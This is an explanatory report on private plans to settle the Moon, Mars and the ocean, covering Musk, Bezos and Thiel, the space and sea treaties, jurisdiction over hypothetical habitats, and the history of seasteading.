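# Tech billionaires' plans to settle space and the ocean, and the gaps in law and governance they expose

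## What private settlement means and who is pursuing it

Private settlement is the founding of permanent communities off Earth or at sea by companies and individuals instead of governments. Its best-known backers are a few founders of American technology companies. Elon Musk wants cities on the Moon and Mars, Jeff Bezos wants enormous numbers of people living in orbit, and Peter Thiel paid for early work on floating communities outside the control of existing states. As of December 2026, nobody lives in such a settlement. The rockets that might carry settlers are more developed than the law that would apply to those settlers. States negotiated the main treaties on space and the sea between 1967 and 1994. These treaties contain many rules about which state is responsible for a private venture but almost none about how private settlers would run a town.

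### Outposts, settlements and self-sufficient settlements

A settlement is a place where people live permanently, whereas staff occupy an outpost in turns and then go home. Astronauts have lived aboard the International Space Station for more than two decades, but it is an outpost, and hardly anyone calls it a settlement. The National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement, describes the station as a workplace with a rotating crew of professionals, resupplied constantly from the ground.

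An outpost can be larger than a settlement. McMurdo Station in Antarctica has room for 1,250 people, but *What is a Space Settlement?* classes it as a fully subsidized research outpost. By the same reasoning, five thousand engineers on two-year contracts at the Moon's south pole would be an outpost, while two hundred people who raised children there and meant to stay would be a settlement.

Advocates disagree about what else belongs in the definition. A bill put to the US Congress in 2016, which the society promoted in *The Space Exploration, Development, and Settlement Act of 2016*, required a settlement to sustain its population through a neutral or positive balance of trade in goods and services. Other advocates proposed the term "communities beyond Earth" and required that the community govern itself. A writer for the National Space Society objected that this wording left out families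 and children. A place can pass the trade test without being able to survive on its own. A port city that imports nearly all its food would pass easily, but its people would starve if the ships stopped. If the definition required self-government, a Martian town under company rule would not count as a settlement, though that question ought to stay open. It is clearer to define settlement by permanence and to ask about trade, survival and government separately.

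Survival is the hardest of these. A self-sufficient settlement would survive if all supply from elsewhere stopped. *Engineering Territory* (Utrata, 2023) quotes Musk setting this standard for a Mars settlement, which should be able "to survive if the resupply ships stop coming from Earth for any reason". Musk presents settlement as insurance against human extinction, which requires self-sufficiency because a town that depends on Earth for medicines, computer chips and spare valves would outlive Earth's civilization by a few years at most.

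### Dwellings at sea

The engineering of a settlement at sea depends mostly on depth. Floating dwellings include converted cruise ships, refitted oil platforms and purpose-built pods, and their residents breathe ordinary air and can leave by boat. A seastead is a permanent dwelling at sea that its builders intend to be independent of existing governments.

Shallow underwater habitats usually hold air at the same pressure as the surrounding water, about three times surface pressure at a depth of 20 metres. This pressure keeps water from rising through an open hatch in the floor, so residents can swim in and out. But they must decompress for many hours before returning to the surface. Researchers have used these habitats since the 1960s for stays of days or weeks, so the habitats count as outposts.

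People cannot live at the pressure of the surrounding water in the deep ocean. At the sea's average depth, roughly 3,700 metres, the pressure is around 370 times that at the surface, and no human can breathe gas that compressed. People there would have to live in a rigid hull at normal pressure, as a submarine's crew does. Their daily life would be more like life on a Moon base than on a houseboat, since they could go outside only in another vehicle.

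### The founders

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and remains its chief executive and chairman. For most of the company's history, its destination was Mars. Musk had recently spoken of sending five uncrewed Starships, SpaceX's largest rocket, there in 2026 and people in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. On 8 February 2026 he put the Moon first. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026), he wrote that SpaceX had turned to "building a self-growing city on the moon", which could take less than ten years, while Mars would take more than twenty. By July he had raised his forecast to tens of thousands of people at a Moon base within a decade. He conceded that this number was rather outrageous when only a dozen or so people had ever been there, as Folk (2026) reported in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará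 'miles' de personas a la Luna*.

SpaceX describes its plans slightly differently to investors. Its prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the company's ultimate aim as "a base on the Moon and cities on other planets". A base may well be an outpost, however many people work there. The company gave investors no timeline for Mars, as Gioino (2026) noted in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, although the board has tied part of Musk's pay to a million people living there. Musk's dates deserve little weight, but his intention deserves more. Utrata, a political theorist who finds it hard to tell which of Musk's pronouncements are sincere, accepts that he has repeated this one for decades and put serious resources behind it.

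Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of the rocket company Blue Origin, wants people to live in habitats built near Earth. At an event in Washington in May 2019, he dismissed settling planets as "planetary chauvinism" and argued for designs that the physicist Gerard O'Neill popularised in the 1970s. These habitats are huge hollow structures that spin to simulate gravity. Axios' *Bezos dreams of our space future* (2019) reported that he hopes for a population of one trillion. Blue Origin now writes of "millions of people" living and working in space for the benefit of Earth.

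Bezos does not expect to build the habitats himself. "Who is going to do this work? Not me," he told the audience, pointing to the schoolchildren in the front rows, according to The Space Review's *Blue Moon and the infrastructure of space settlement* (2019). In his plan, his own generation's job is to build the infrastructure: cheap rockets and a lander that can reach the Moon's ice. Bezos has set no date for a habitat, which makes the plan hard to test. Self-sufficiency also plays a much smaller part in his plan than in Musk's. Utrata contrasts Musk's politically independent settlements, which she likens to settler colonialism, with Bezos's habitats, which would extend an existing economy outward from Earth and which she likens to empire.

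Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, came to the subject through politics. He gave seed money to the Seasteading Institute, which Patri Friedman, a former Google programmer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, set up in 2008. The institute is based on the idea of exit, which means leaving a government one dislikes instead of changing it from within. Thiel has argued that more countries would mean more freedom. According to the historian Quinn Slobodian, whose account Lynch retells in *Chasing Utopia, Startup Style*, Thiel supposed that states would hesitate to raise taxes if wealthy residents could take their capital to a competitor. Friedman has since founded Pronomos Capital, an investment fund that backs new cities on land and had raised a little over $13 million from Thiel and others by 2024. By comparison, SpaceX spent $3 billion developing Starship in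 2025 alone.

That difference in scale explains why the space founders get most of the attention. Musk and Bezos combine money and rockets with a declared wish to settle space. Many other people have wanted to settle space but had no rockets. Governments have rockets, but they have mostly planned outposts rather than permanent settlements. In 2022, for example, the NASA official whom Utrata cites expected people to live on the Moon "for lengthy periods" by 2030.

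Musk and Bezos pay for their plans partly with their own money. Gioino valued Musk's existing SpaceX shares at about $825 billion in June 2026, and Bezos has funded Blue Origin from his fortune. Both companies also receive public money through large US government contracts. SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, brought in more than two thirds of the company's revenue in early 2026, while its space and AI divisions lost money, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026).

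SpaceX is far ahead of Blue Origin in transport. It reports that it has launched more than 80 percent of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. Starship, which its Moon and Mars plans depend on, reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released a batch of satellites, though SpaceX ended the flight early for safety, according to Scripps News's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Blue Origin's large rocket, New Glenn, exploded on its launch pad in late May, and the company promised to fly again before the end of the year, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026).

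Musk's personal control of SpaceX also matters. His special shares carry ten votes each, and the company warns investors that he can decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. A more ordinary company might give up on a Mars city after a few bad years, but SpaceX's other shareholders could not force it to do so.

As of December 2026, there is no settlement off Earth, private or governmental. No country has recognised a seastead as a state, and no founder has built a permanent settlement in the deep ocean.

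### Ownership, jurisdiction and sovereignty

If a Canadian buys a flat in Lisbon, ownership lets her live in it, rent it out, sell it and keep strangers out. Portugal still sets the fire code, taxes the rent and tries anyone who commits a burglary there, because it has jurisdiction, the legal power to make and enforce rules over people, places or objects. Portugal also has sovereignty over the land, which means it is the highest authority there and no other state may exercise power there without its consent. It would keep that sovereignty even if Canadians bought every flat in Lisbon.

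Her ownership depends on the other two. It has value because a Portuguese registry records her title and a Portuguese court would remove a squatter.

A state can also have jurisdiction where no state is sovereign. No state may claim the high seas, but a cargo ship there is under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. Space law is similar. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may claim the Moon, but a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it has registered and their crews. A company could therefore own a habitat on the Moon, and some state's law would apply inside. Owning the ground underneath would be much harder, because the Moon has no sovereign to grant title or keep a land registry.

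The record on land suggests that buying or building a place is not enough to escape a government, though founders who want to do so sometimes write as if it were. Próspera, a zone on the Honduran island of Roatán backed with money from Thiel, operates under a law that lets such zones run their own courts, schools and security agencies. Lynch points out that Honduran law still applies there. Honduras has lent the zone part of its jurisdiction, and Hondurans later elected a president who had promised to repeal the arrangement. Próspera could not simply declare the matter closed, as a sovereign might, so it brought a claim for nearly $11 billion before an international tribunal.

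However, owners have become rulers before. The British East India Company began as a modest trading firm and came to govern large parts of the Indian subcontinent. Utrata argues that the new projects repeat this pattern, because their promoters first describe space or the sea as empty territory and then propose to rule it. She grants that modern states are far stronger than the monarchies that chartered the old companies, and that those companies often had their own armies. The comparison is most useful as a warning that a company can gain governing powers it did not have at the start.

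### What a settlement's government has to supply

Someone has to govern a settlement, whether a state, a company or the residents themselves, and the work comes down to four tasks.

A sealed habitat needs safety rules first, because one household's fire or leaking airlock can kill the neighbours. An authority has to set standards for air, pressure and quarantine, and its inspectors need the power to enter people's homes, so officials would have more control over private life than they do in most towns on Earth.

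A settlement also needs property rules on who may dig which patch of ice, whether residents can own their quarters or only rent them, and what they keep if they leave. The founder will probably have built everything there, so most of these rights will belong to the founder by default.

Settlers would also have disputes over unpaid wages, workplace injuries, assaults and divorces. Resolving them takes a judge whom both sides accept and someone able to enforce the judgment. Courts on Earth could hear some cases by radio. A message to Mars takes about three to twenty-two minutes each way, which is tolerable for written pleadings, but a marshal sent to enforce a ruling would need months to arrive.

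A settlement would also have to limit its rulers' power. An authority that controls the air, the housing and the courts can punish critics without passing a law, so settlers would want protections it could not revoke, such as elections, independent judges or a guaranteed passage home. Even a committed advocate of settlement, Dale Skran, writing for the National Space Society, rejects commercially owned company towns in space, arguing that those on Earth were unpleasant to live in and incapable of long-term growth. Workers on Earth could at least walk from one company town to the next, but efficient launch opportunities between Mars and Earth come about every 26 months, and settlers who wanted to leave might have to buy their tickets from the company that ran the settlement.

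## What the treaties on space and the sea settle, 1967 to 1994

The treaties on space and the sea would apply to a town, although they were written with satellites, astronauts and mining ships in mind more than towns. Almost wherever a founder puts a habitat, some state will have jurisdiction over it and some duty to control what happens there.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty came into force in October 1967, and 118 states had joined it by October 2025, including every state that has launched people into space. The treaty fills only six pages in the United Nations (2002) collection of space treaties.

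Under Article I, all states may explore and use space, with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". A settlement therefore needs no permit from any international body. But other states have the same freedom, so settlers who found ice in a crater could not lawfully keep others out. States must also use space for the benefit of all countries, a duty the drafters did not define in any detail.

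Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. On Earth, states have often acquired territory by occupying it for a long time. The treaty rules this out in space, so an American town on Mars would not make the land around it American territory, however long it stood there. Because the article refers only to "national" appropriation, lawyers still argue over whether a company may own land in space.

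Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty matters most for private settlement. It makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, although governments do not usually answer for what their companies do abroad. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for a company's activities. The treaty does not define "appropriate" or specify how close the supervision must be. If a firm has its registered office in Luxembourg, its managers in California and its launch site in New Zealand, any of the three countries could plausibly be the appropriate state. Still, at least one state must authorize and supervise the firm, and a company that settled Mars without any state's approval would put its home state in breach of the treaty.

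Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes states liable for damage, and the Liability Convention of 1972 adds the details. A "launching State" is one that launches an object, pays or arranges for the launch, or provides the territory or the facility. It must pay for any damage the object does on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft, even if nobody was at fault. For damage to another state's spacecraft elsewhere, it pays only if it or its people were at fault. Because liability depends on the launch, the launching states would remain liable even if a company sold its Moon habitat, went bankrupt or declared independence.

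Settlers get little from these rules. The Liability Convention does not cover damage to the launching state's nationals, or to foreigners while they take part in operating the space object. If an airlock failed and killed an American in a habitat that the United States had launched, her family would have no claim under the convention and would have to sue under national law. A foreign resident's family might have a claim, depending on whether living in a habitat counts as helping to operate it.

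Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives the state of registry "jurisdiction and control" over a space object and its personnel, both in flight and on the surface of the Moon or Mars. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state may register an object, and if there are several, they must agree which one will do so. A founder could choose where to launch, but could not buy a registration from a state that had no part in the launch.

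The treaty's terms fit a settlement less well as it grows. A module that arrives from Earth is clearly a space object, but a house with walls of lunar soil may not be, even though the treaty protects the ownership of objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body". The word "personnel" suits a crew but is odd for a retired couple or a child born on Mars.

Two more articles set out states' duties to each other. Under Article IX, states must act with due regard for each other's interests and avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. A state must consult other states first if it expects its own activity, or that of one of its companies, to interfere harmfully with theirs. Those states can ask for talks but cannot veto the activity. Under Article XII, stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies must be open to representatives of other states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable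 notice. The treaty gives outsiders no other way to look inside a settlement. Article XII would not cover the free-floating habitats that Bezos prefers, because they would not be on a celestial body.

### The Moon Agreement and the L5 Society

In December 1979 the UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement, which comes closer to a code for settlements. It applies to every body in the solar system except the Earth. A state may place a station anywhere on or below the surface but may use only the area the station needs. It must tell the UN Secretary-General where the station is and what it is for, and report every year on whether that has changed. Every person on the Moon, including a retired couple who settle there, counts as an astronaut and so has a right to help in an emergency. Stations must shelter anyone in distress, and other states may inspect them without offering access to their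 own in return.

The Moon Agreement was contentious because of Article 11, which declares the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state, company or person may own any part of the surface or subsurface, or minerals still in the ground, unless a later international regime provides otherwise. Parties undertake to set up that regime when mining "is about to become feasible" and to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

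The most energetic opponents were people who wanted to live in space. Enthusiasts had founded the L5 Society in 1975 to promote O'Neill's habitats and named it after a point on the Moon's orbit where a habitat could stay in place. It had only about 3,500 members, but it hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had been the chief American negotiator on deep-seabed resources. He had also represented the Kennecott Copper Corporation during the law of the sea talks, according to the Multinational Monitor (1980).

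Ratiner (1979), in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, based his case against the Moon Agreement on the seabed negotiations. The UN had declared seabed minerals the "common heritage of mankind" in 1970, and negotiators had since spent years working out what that meant. In their draft, an international authority controlled all mining, and an assembly with one vote per country stood above its other organs. The authority could limit production and tax miners, and companies had to hand over their technology to its own mining company, the Enterprise. The Moon Agreement also used the phrase "common heritage of mankind", so Ratiner expected the same regime. He argued that the agreement was in practice a moratorium, because a company might have to spend money for 15 or 20 years before it mined anything, and no company would do so if a future conference could then refuse it permission.

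He also thought it a bad bargain. At sea, the United States was giving up control over minerals in return for freedom of navigation for its warships and submarines. In space it already had freedom of movement under the Outer Space Treaty, so it would give up the minerals and get nothing in return.

The State Department replied that the agreement contained no moratorium and did not oblige the United States to join a later regime it disliked. It also said that common heritage on the Moon need not mean what it had come to mean at sea. The text supports this argument, since it says the common heritage principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement". In Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*, one exasperated official said, "You'll still be able to make a buck off the moon". *Moon Treaty Update* (Henson, 1980) reported that Delbert Smith, a member of an aerospace institute's legal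 task force, proposed that the Senate attach reservations to protect private industry.

The State Department had the better reading of the text, because nothing in Article 11 prohibits mining before the regime exists, but Ratiner's argument about investors was stronger. *Moon Treaty Hearings* (L5 News, 1980) reports that two technical witnesses at Senate hearings in July 1980 considered lunar mining feasible but economically speculative, and thought the agreement's most damaging feature was probably that it discouraged private initiative. Ratiner's own office wrote that account, so it may be biased toward his side. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, described his attitude to the agreement as "massive indifference" and preferred to delay legal regimes until the activities they governed were feasible.

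The campaign had impressive reach for a group that size. In October 1979 the two senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, wrote to the Secretary of State to oppose the agreement. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*, United Technologies, which made aircraft engines and helicopters, bought newspaper advertisements warning against "socializing the moon". L5 also raised the question of who would govern settlers. Its advertisement in L5 News (1980) quoted an unnamed delegate to the UN space committee as saying that "of course people in space will have no civil liberties". The society offered no evidence for the remark, and the agreement neither denies nor guarantees settlers' civil liberties.

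President Carter's administration sent the agreement to an interagency committee, which never submitted its report. After Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, officials considered the matter dead, according to L5 News' *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982). L5's supporters gave the society most of the credit, and it certainly helped to delay a signature until an unsympathetic president took office. But aerospace and mining companies also opposed the agreement, and the Soviet Union and China never signed it, though L5 had no influence there. American reluctance may have put off some other countries. Venezuela indicated in early 1980 that it would not sign unless the United States signed first, and it joined only in 2016.

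The Moon Agreement has been in force since 1984, but it had only 17 parties in January 2025, according to the United Nations' official list, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*. None of them launches its own astronauts. France and India signed but never ratified, and Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, found the withdrawal unsurprising because the country had joined the American-led Artemis Accords. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* also lists Colombia, which may be a mix-up with the Outer Space Treaty.

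### The law of the sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) took nine years to negotiate and is far longer and more exact than the space treaties. In May 2023, 168 countries and the European Union were parties, according to Wikipedia's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*. The United States is not a party, though it accepts most of the convention's rules on navigation and coastal zones as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

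The convention divides the sea by distance from the coast. A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres). Foreign ships may pass through but not stop to live there. The exclusive economic zone runs from the edge of the territorial sea to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls resources and structures in this zone, but foreign ships may sail freely. The high seas lie beyond every state's zones.

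The seabed's boundaries are separate from those of the water above it. A coastal state has rights over the continental shelf to at least 200 nautical miles and, where the geology allows, to 350 or occasionally farther. A habitat can therefore float on the high seas above a seabed whose resources belong to a coastal state. The seabed beyond all continental shelves is called the Area.

Articles 60 and 80 are the main obstacle to a seastead near land. Article 60 gives a coastal state the exclusive right to build artificial islands in its economic zone or to authorise others to build them. The state's jurisdiction over these islands includes customs, taxes, health, safety and immigration. Article 80 extends the same rules to structures on the continental shelf. An artificial island also has no waters of its own. Article 121 defines an island as a naturally formed area of land, so building on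 a reef does not create a claim to the fish within 200 nautical miles.

Article 60 gives the coastal state exclusive rights over all artificial islands in its zone, but only over "installations and structures" that serve an economic purpose or may interfere with its own rights there. The convention defines none of these terms, so a founder could argue that a floating house is an installation with no economic purpose. Few coastal states would accept the argument, especially if residents paid rent, which would suggest an economic purpose. Article 59 covers conflicts over rights that the convention assigns to nobody. States are to resolve them "on the basis of equity and in the light of all the relevant circumstances", a standard that makes the outcome hard for a founder to predict.

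All states are free to construct artificial islands on the high seas, but under Article 89 none may claim sovereignty over any part of those waters. Order there depends mainly on the state that registers each ship, called its flag state. Under Articles 91 to 94, the flag state must have a "genuine link" to the ship, normally has sole jurisdiction over it on the high seas, and must exercise effective control over it in "administrative, technical and social matters".

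Many states nevertheless register ships for foreign owners who have little other connection with the state. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, explains in *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* that no binding international rules govern how a state registers ships. The owners of a seastead could therefore choose a state of registration much more easily than the owners of a Moon habitat could. Such registration does not always lead to lawlessness, though. The law article *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025) finds that the old worry that registries were too far from foreign-owned ships to control them has largely subsided.

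The convention makes the Area and its minerals the common heritage of mankind, the principle that Ratiner feared. No state or person may appropriate any part of them. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's parties, controls mining, and a company needs a contract with the authority and sponsorship from a member state.

The Reagan administration kept the United States out of the convention because it objected to the mining rules, above all the limits on production and the sharing of profits. Most other industrial countries also stayed out. In July 1994, shortly before the convention came into force, states changed these rules through a separate agreement. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, ended the Enterprise's guaranteed funding, and required the Enterprise to begin operating through joint ventures. It also let groups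 of states in the authority's council block decisions, and reserved a seat for the United States if it ever joined. Most industrial countries then ratified the convention, but the US Senate has never approved it.

These changes undercut Ratiner's central claim. He had told Congress that the meaning of common heritage was so well settled that one could predict the seabed regime "with certainty". Fifteen years later, much of the regime he had described was gone, though the phrase remained. But industrial countries won the changes by refusing to join until they got them, which supports his advice against signing first and negotiating afterwards.

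### One habitat in five places

Suppose a Japanese company builds a habitat for 100 people of various nationalities. It considers three anchorages off Portugal, a site on the deep seabed and a site on the Moon. It would register the habitat as a ship in Panama if it chose the farthest anchorage, and it would launch the Moon version from Florida on an American rocket.

| Place | Who has jurisdiction | Who must approve | Who is liable for damage |
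|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nautical miles offshore | Portugal, in full | Portugal | The company, in Portuguese courts |
| 100 nautical miles offshore | Portugal, over the structure and life aboard | Portugal | The company, normally in Portuguese courts |
| 300 nautical miles offshore | Panama, as flag state | Panama; also Portugal for a structure on its continental shelf | The company; Panama only if it breaches its own duties |
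| Seabed of the Area | Uncertain; probably Japan or a flag state | No international body, unless the habitat mines | The company; a state only if it breaches its own duties |
| The Moon | Japan or the United States, whichever registers it | Japan for the habitat, the United States for the launch | Japan and the United States towards other states; the company under national law |

Eight nautical miles from shore, the habitat is legally much like a building in Lisbon, and Portugal can tax it, inspect it and send the police. At 100 nautical miles, Portugal has no sovereignty over the water but still has nearly all the powers that would matter to a resident. It would probably treat the habitat as a structure, though the company might insist that it is a Panamanian ship exercising its freedom of navigation. A vessel anchored in one place for three years with families aboard is not navigating in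 any ordinary sense.

The third anchorage offers the most freedom, but the habitat is still under Panama's jurisdiction there. Residents who disliked Panamanian law could persuade the company to register it elsewhere. It would still need a flag, because any state's warship may board a ship without nationality, and no state would protect it. If the company replaced the floating habitat with a tower on the seabed, it might need Portugal's approval again, since Portugal claims a continental shelf far beyond 200 nautical miles. The company would be free under the convention to build an artificial island where no state has a continental shelf, but the convention does not assign jurisdiction over such an island to any state.

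The seabed authority regulates "activities in the Area", which the convention defines as exploring for minerals and extracting them. People who only lived there would be doing neither. They could not own the seabed under their habitat and would have to show reasonable regard for any miners nearby. If they dug up metal to sell, they would need a contract and a sponsoring state. If they did not, Japan could still regulate the company because it is Japanese, and a flag state could do so if the habitat counted as a ship, but neither would have an exclusive claim.

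The company would face more government oversight on the Moon than at the third anchorage. Japan would have to authorise the habitat and keep supervising it, and the United States would have to license the launch. Both would be launching states, so if the habitat's power plant damaged a Chinese station through carelessness, China could claim full compensation from either. The Liability Convention's fault rule covers people only if they are "on board" a space object. A Chinese geologist injured while walking outside would have to rely on the Outer Space Treaty, which makes the launching states liable but does not specify whether anyone has to prove fault.

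### Gaps, vague rules and rules nobody enforces

People often call space or the high seas a "legal vacuum". The phrase covers three different problems, and each needs a different remedy.

No treaty assigns jurisdiction over an artificial island beyond every continental shelf, and none provides for approving a dwelling in the Area that is not used for mining. In space, no treaty provides a court for disputes between residents of neighbouring habitats under different registries. Nor does any space treaty give settlers a vote, a passage home or any other protection against the owner of their habitat. Their only rights would come from the supervising state's law and its human rights commitments. States would have to agree on new rules or extend their national laws to fill these gaps.

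Some gaps are deliberate. In 1980 Frosch wanted to wait, and in 2026 the American delegate to the UN's space law subcommittee still saw no need for further binding agreements. "The current international legal framework is effective," the delegate said, according to the transcript in *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

Vague rules are more common. "Appropriate State Party", "continuing supervision", "due regard" and "genuine link" impose real duties, but two governments could disagree in good faith about what they require. A state that licensed a Mars town and then never supervised it would break Article VI on any reading, but it is unclear whether an inspection every two years would be enough. National licensing laws, court decisions or years of consistent practice can make these terms precise.

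Other rules are clear enough, but nobody makes states obey them. Flag states have long had a duty to control their ships, yet a state that neglects it mostly risks complaints from other governments. Under the law of the sea, courts can hear many disputes between parties without fresh consent from both sides, but the Outer Space Treaty provides no such courts. Under the Liability Convention, a commission can decide a claim, but its award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed in advance to accept it. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Colombia declared in 2024 that part of the geostationary orbit, the ring where satellites stay above one spot on the equator, is Colombian. That is hard to reconcile with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, but no court has automatic jurisdiction to rule on it. A state can also leave the treaty on one year's notice, though many lawyers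 believe that the ban on claiming territory has become customary law and would still bind it.

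## Attempts to found private communities at sea, 1967 to 2026

People were declaring new countries at sea decades before technology founders took an interest. The early attempts relied on gaps in the law at the time, and coastal states either closed those gaps or sent police despite them.

### Sealand, Rose Island and Minerva

In 1967 Paddy Roy Bates, a former British army major who ran a pirate radio station, occupied a wartime gun platform about seven nautical miles off Suffolk and proclaimed it the Principality of Sealand. Britain's territorial sea then ended three nautical miles from the coast. After a shooting incident in 1968, an English court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the fort. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles, which put the fort inside it. Bates's family still keeps the fort occupied. Friedman and Taylor (2012), in *Seasteading*, credit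 Sealand with "a certain degree of international recognition", but no state has formally recognised it.

Italy acted faster against the Republic of Rose Island, which the engineer Giorgio Rosa declared in 1968 on a platform he had built on pillars 11 kilometres off Rimini, just outside Italian waters at the time. Italian police occupied it within weeks, and the navy blew it up the following winter. In 1972 Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, and his group dredged sand onto the Minerva reefs, which are submerged at high tide, in the South Pacific and proclaimed a republic there. The king of Tonga claimed the reefs and sent an expedition to take down the flag. Today all three sites lie in some state's territorial sea or exclusive economic zone, so a founder could no longer claim that the law left them open to settlement.

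States have also acted against offshore ventures without going near them. Friedman and Taylor describe how Britain made it illegal for British businesses to advertise on the pirate radio ships of the 1960s. The United States made it a crime to carry passengers out to gambling ships. A community at sea also needs customers and suppliers, most of whom live under a state's jurisdiction.

### Government as an industry

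Patri Friedman gave the movement a theory that treats government as an industry. He set it out in *Dynamic Geography* (Friedman, 2002) and presented it to a wider audience in *Beyond Folk Activism* (Cato Unbound, 2009), an essay for the online journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In this theory, countries are firms that sell services to citizens, and the market serves its customers badly for two reasons. Entry is nearly impossible, because states have claimed all the land and a new government must beat an old one in a war, an election or a revolution. Switching is also hard, because emigrants face border controls and have to leave much of their lives behind. Firms in such a market have little reason to treat customers well, and Friedman thought that governments treated citizens badly as a result.

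He concluded that campaigning for better policies was mostly a waste of time, because institutions produce policies and the degree of competition among states shapes institutions. Friedman and Taylor later described a catch-22 in which only governments can pass the reforms that would expose them to competition, but governments without competitors have no reason to do so. They made the same complaint about free zones and charter cities, which are new cities with their own rules on land that a host country sets aside, because both depend on the host's consent.

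The ocean was supposed to make it easier to start a new government and to leave an existing one. No state owns the high seas, so a founder would have to pay only for a platform. Friedman and Taylor expected early floating space to cost about as much as property in a major American city. Heavy objects are also cheap to move on water, so a family that disliked its government could tow its home to a different one's territory. Friedman called this "dynamic geography".

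Movable homes would also answer an objection to the idea that people can discipline governments by leaving. The economist Bryan Caplan had pointed out that bad government lowers property prices. If a tax rise cuts the value of a house on land from $400,000 to $330,000, the owner loses $70,000 whether she stays or sells, so leaving gains her nothing. If the house floats and a tow costs $20,000, she can move it somewhere it is still worth $400,000, so her government can take little more from her than the cost of the tow.

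Friedman and Taylor added that a badly run seastead would empty as its residents floated away, so governments could fail without bloodshed. They did not expect other countries to recognise seasteads for some time, and aimed for autonomy in practice.

Thiel gave the Seasteading Institute $500,000 when it started in 2008. In 2010 the institute announced that he would give another $250,000 and match others' donations up to $100,000. Digital Trends' *Peter Thiel funds Bioshock-esque project to construct floating sovereign nations* later put his donations at $1.25 million.

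He explained his reasons in *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009). "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," he wrote, urging libertarians to escape politics instead of trying to win at it. He saw three places they could go. The internet was already available, but he thought an escape into it might be imaginary. Space was limitless, but he did not expect a libertarian society there before the second half of the century. The sea was a middle option, and he thought settling it was already affordable or soon would be.

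The passage of the essay that drew the most anger was Thiel's claim that the growth in welfare recipients since 1920, together with votes for women, had turned "capitalist democracy" into an oxymoron. He later added that he did not want to take the vote from anyone but had little hope that voting would make things better. Friedman's theory allows for seasteads with or without elections. But Thiel, its main financial backer, was skeptical of democracy, which gave critics reason to ask what protection residents would have apart from leaving.

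The institute had trouble building anything. Wayne Gramlich, the software engineer who founded it with Friedman, cared about the engineering but did not share the politics. According to *Seasteading is making a comeback* (Baxter, 2025), he wanted to start small, but the board voted to build a large seastead right away. The institute's first major design was a resort for 200 people, about the size of a city block, and the financial crisis made it unaffordable. The founders had hoped to float a prototype in San Francisco Bay by 2010 but did not. By then Gramlich had left the board because he worried that someone would die at Ephemerisle, a festival on lashed-together boats that Friedman had started in the river delta near Sacramento.

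### Whether people would move

The theory depends on homes that are cheap to move and people who are willing to move them. Friedman and Taylor inferred from the cost of towing oil platforms that moving a structure would cost a small fraction of its value. That may be right for a whole platform, but a family with a flat on a 200-person platform cannot take the flat with them when they leave. They could take their home only if it floated separately, and small, cheap floating homes do best in sheltered water. Gramlich considered a raft of plastic bottles for a protected cove and something like an oil rig for the open sea. The structures best suited to the high seas are therefore the hardest for one household to move. Sheltered water is nearly always close to land, so the most movable homes tend to end up in territorial waters, where a state is sovereign.

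Towing a home also changes less in law than the theory suggests. A ship on the high seas stays under its flag state's jurisdiction, so its owner could cross the Pacific without changing governments. To change governments, the owner would have to register the ship in another state, which requires paperwork but not moving the ship. Moving would give a household the more modest freedom to get away from a particular seastead's house rules or leave a coastal state's zone.

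The best objection is that residents' jobs, friends and family would hold a floating city together, leaving its government with about as much power over them as New York's has over its residents. Lee (2010), in *The Problem with Seasteading*, illustrated this by imagining that his apartment building in Manhattan could float. Its owners could move it to another state or country at any time, but they never would, because the tenants pay to live in Manhattan and would be furious. Lee also doubted that a city of any size could work without power plants, water mains and other expensive infrastructure that has to stay in place.

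Lee also tested the idea against what people already do. Anyone who mainly wants the government to leave them alone can buy a cabin in Wyoming, yet people have been moving to highly taxed, highly regulated cities for decades. The comparison is not quite fair to people who want different laws, because a cabin in Wyoming is still under American law. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point in *I’m Not Seaing It*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A group that wants to govern itself and move on when the locals interfere could already live in trucks and trailers, but hardly anyone finds that plan persuasive.

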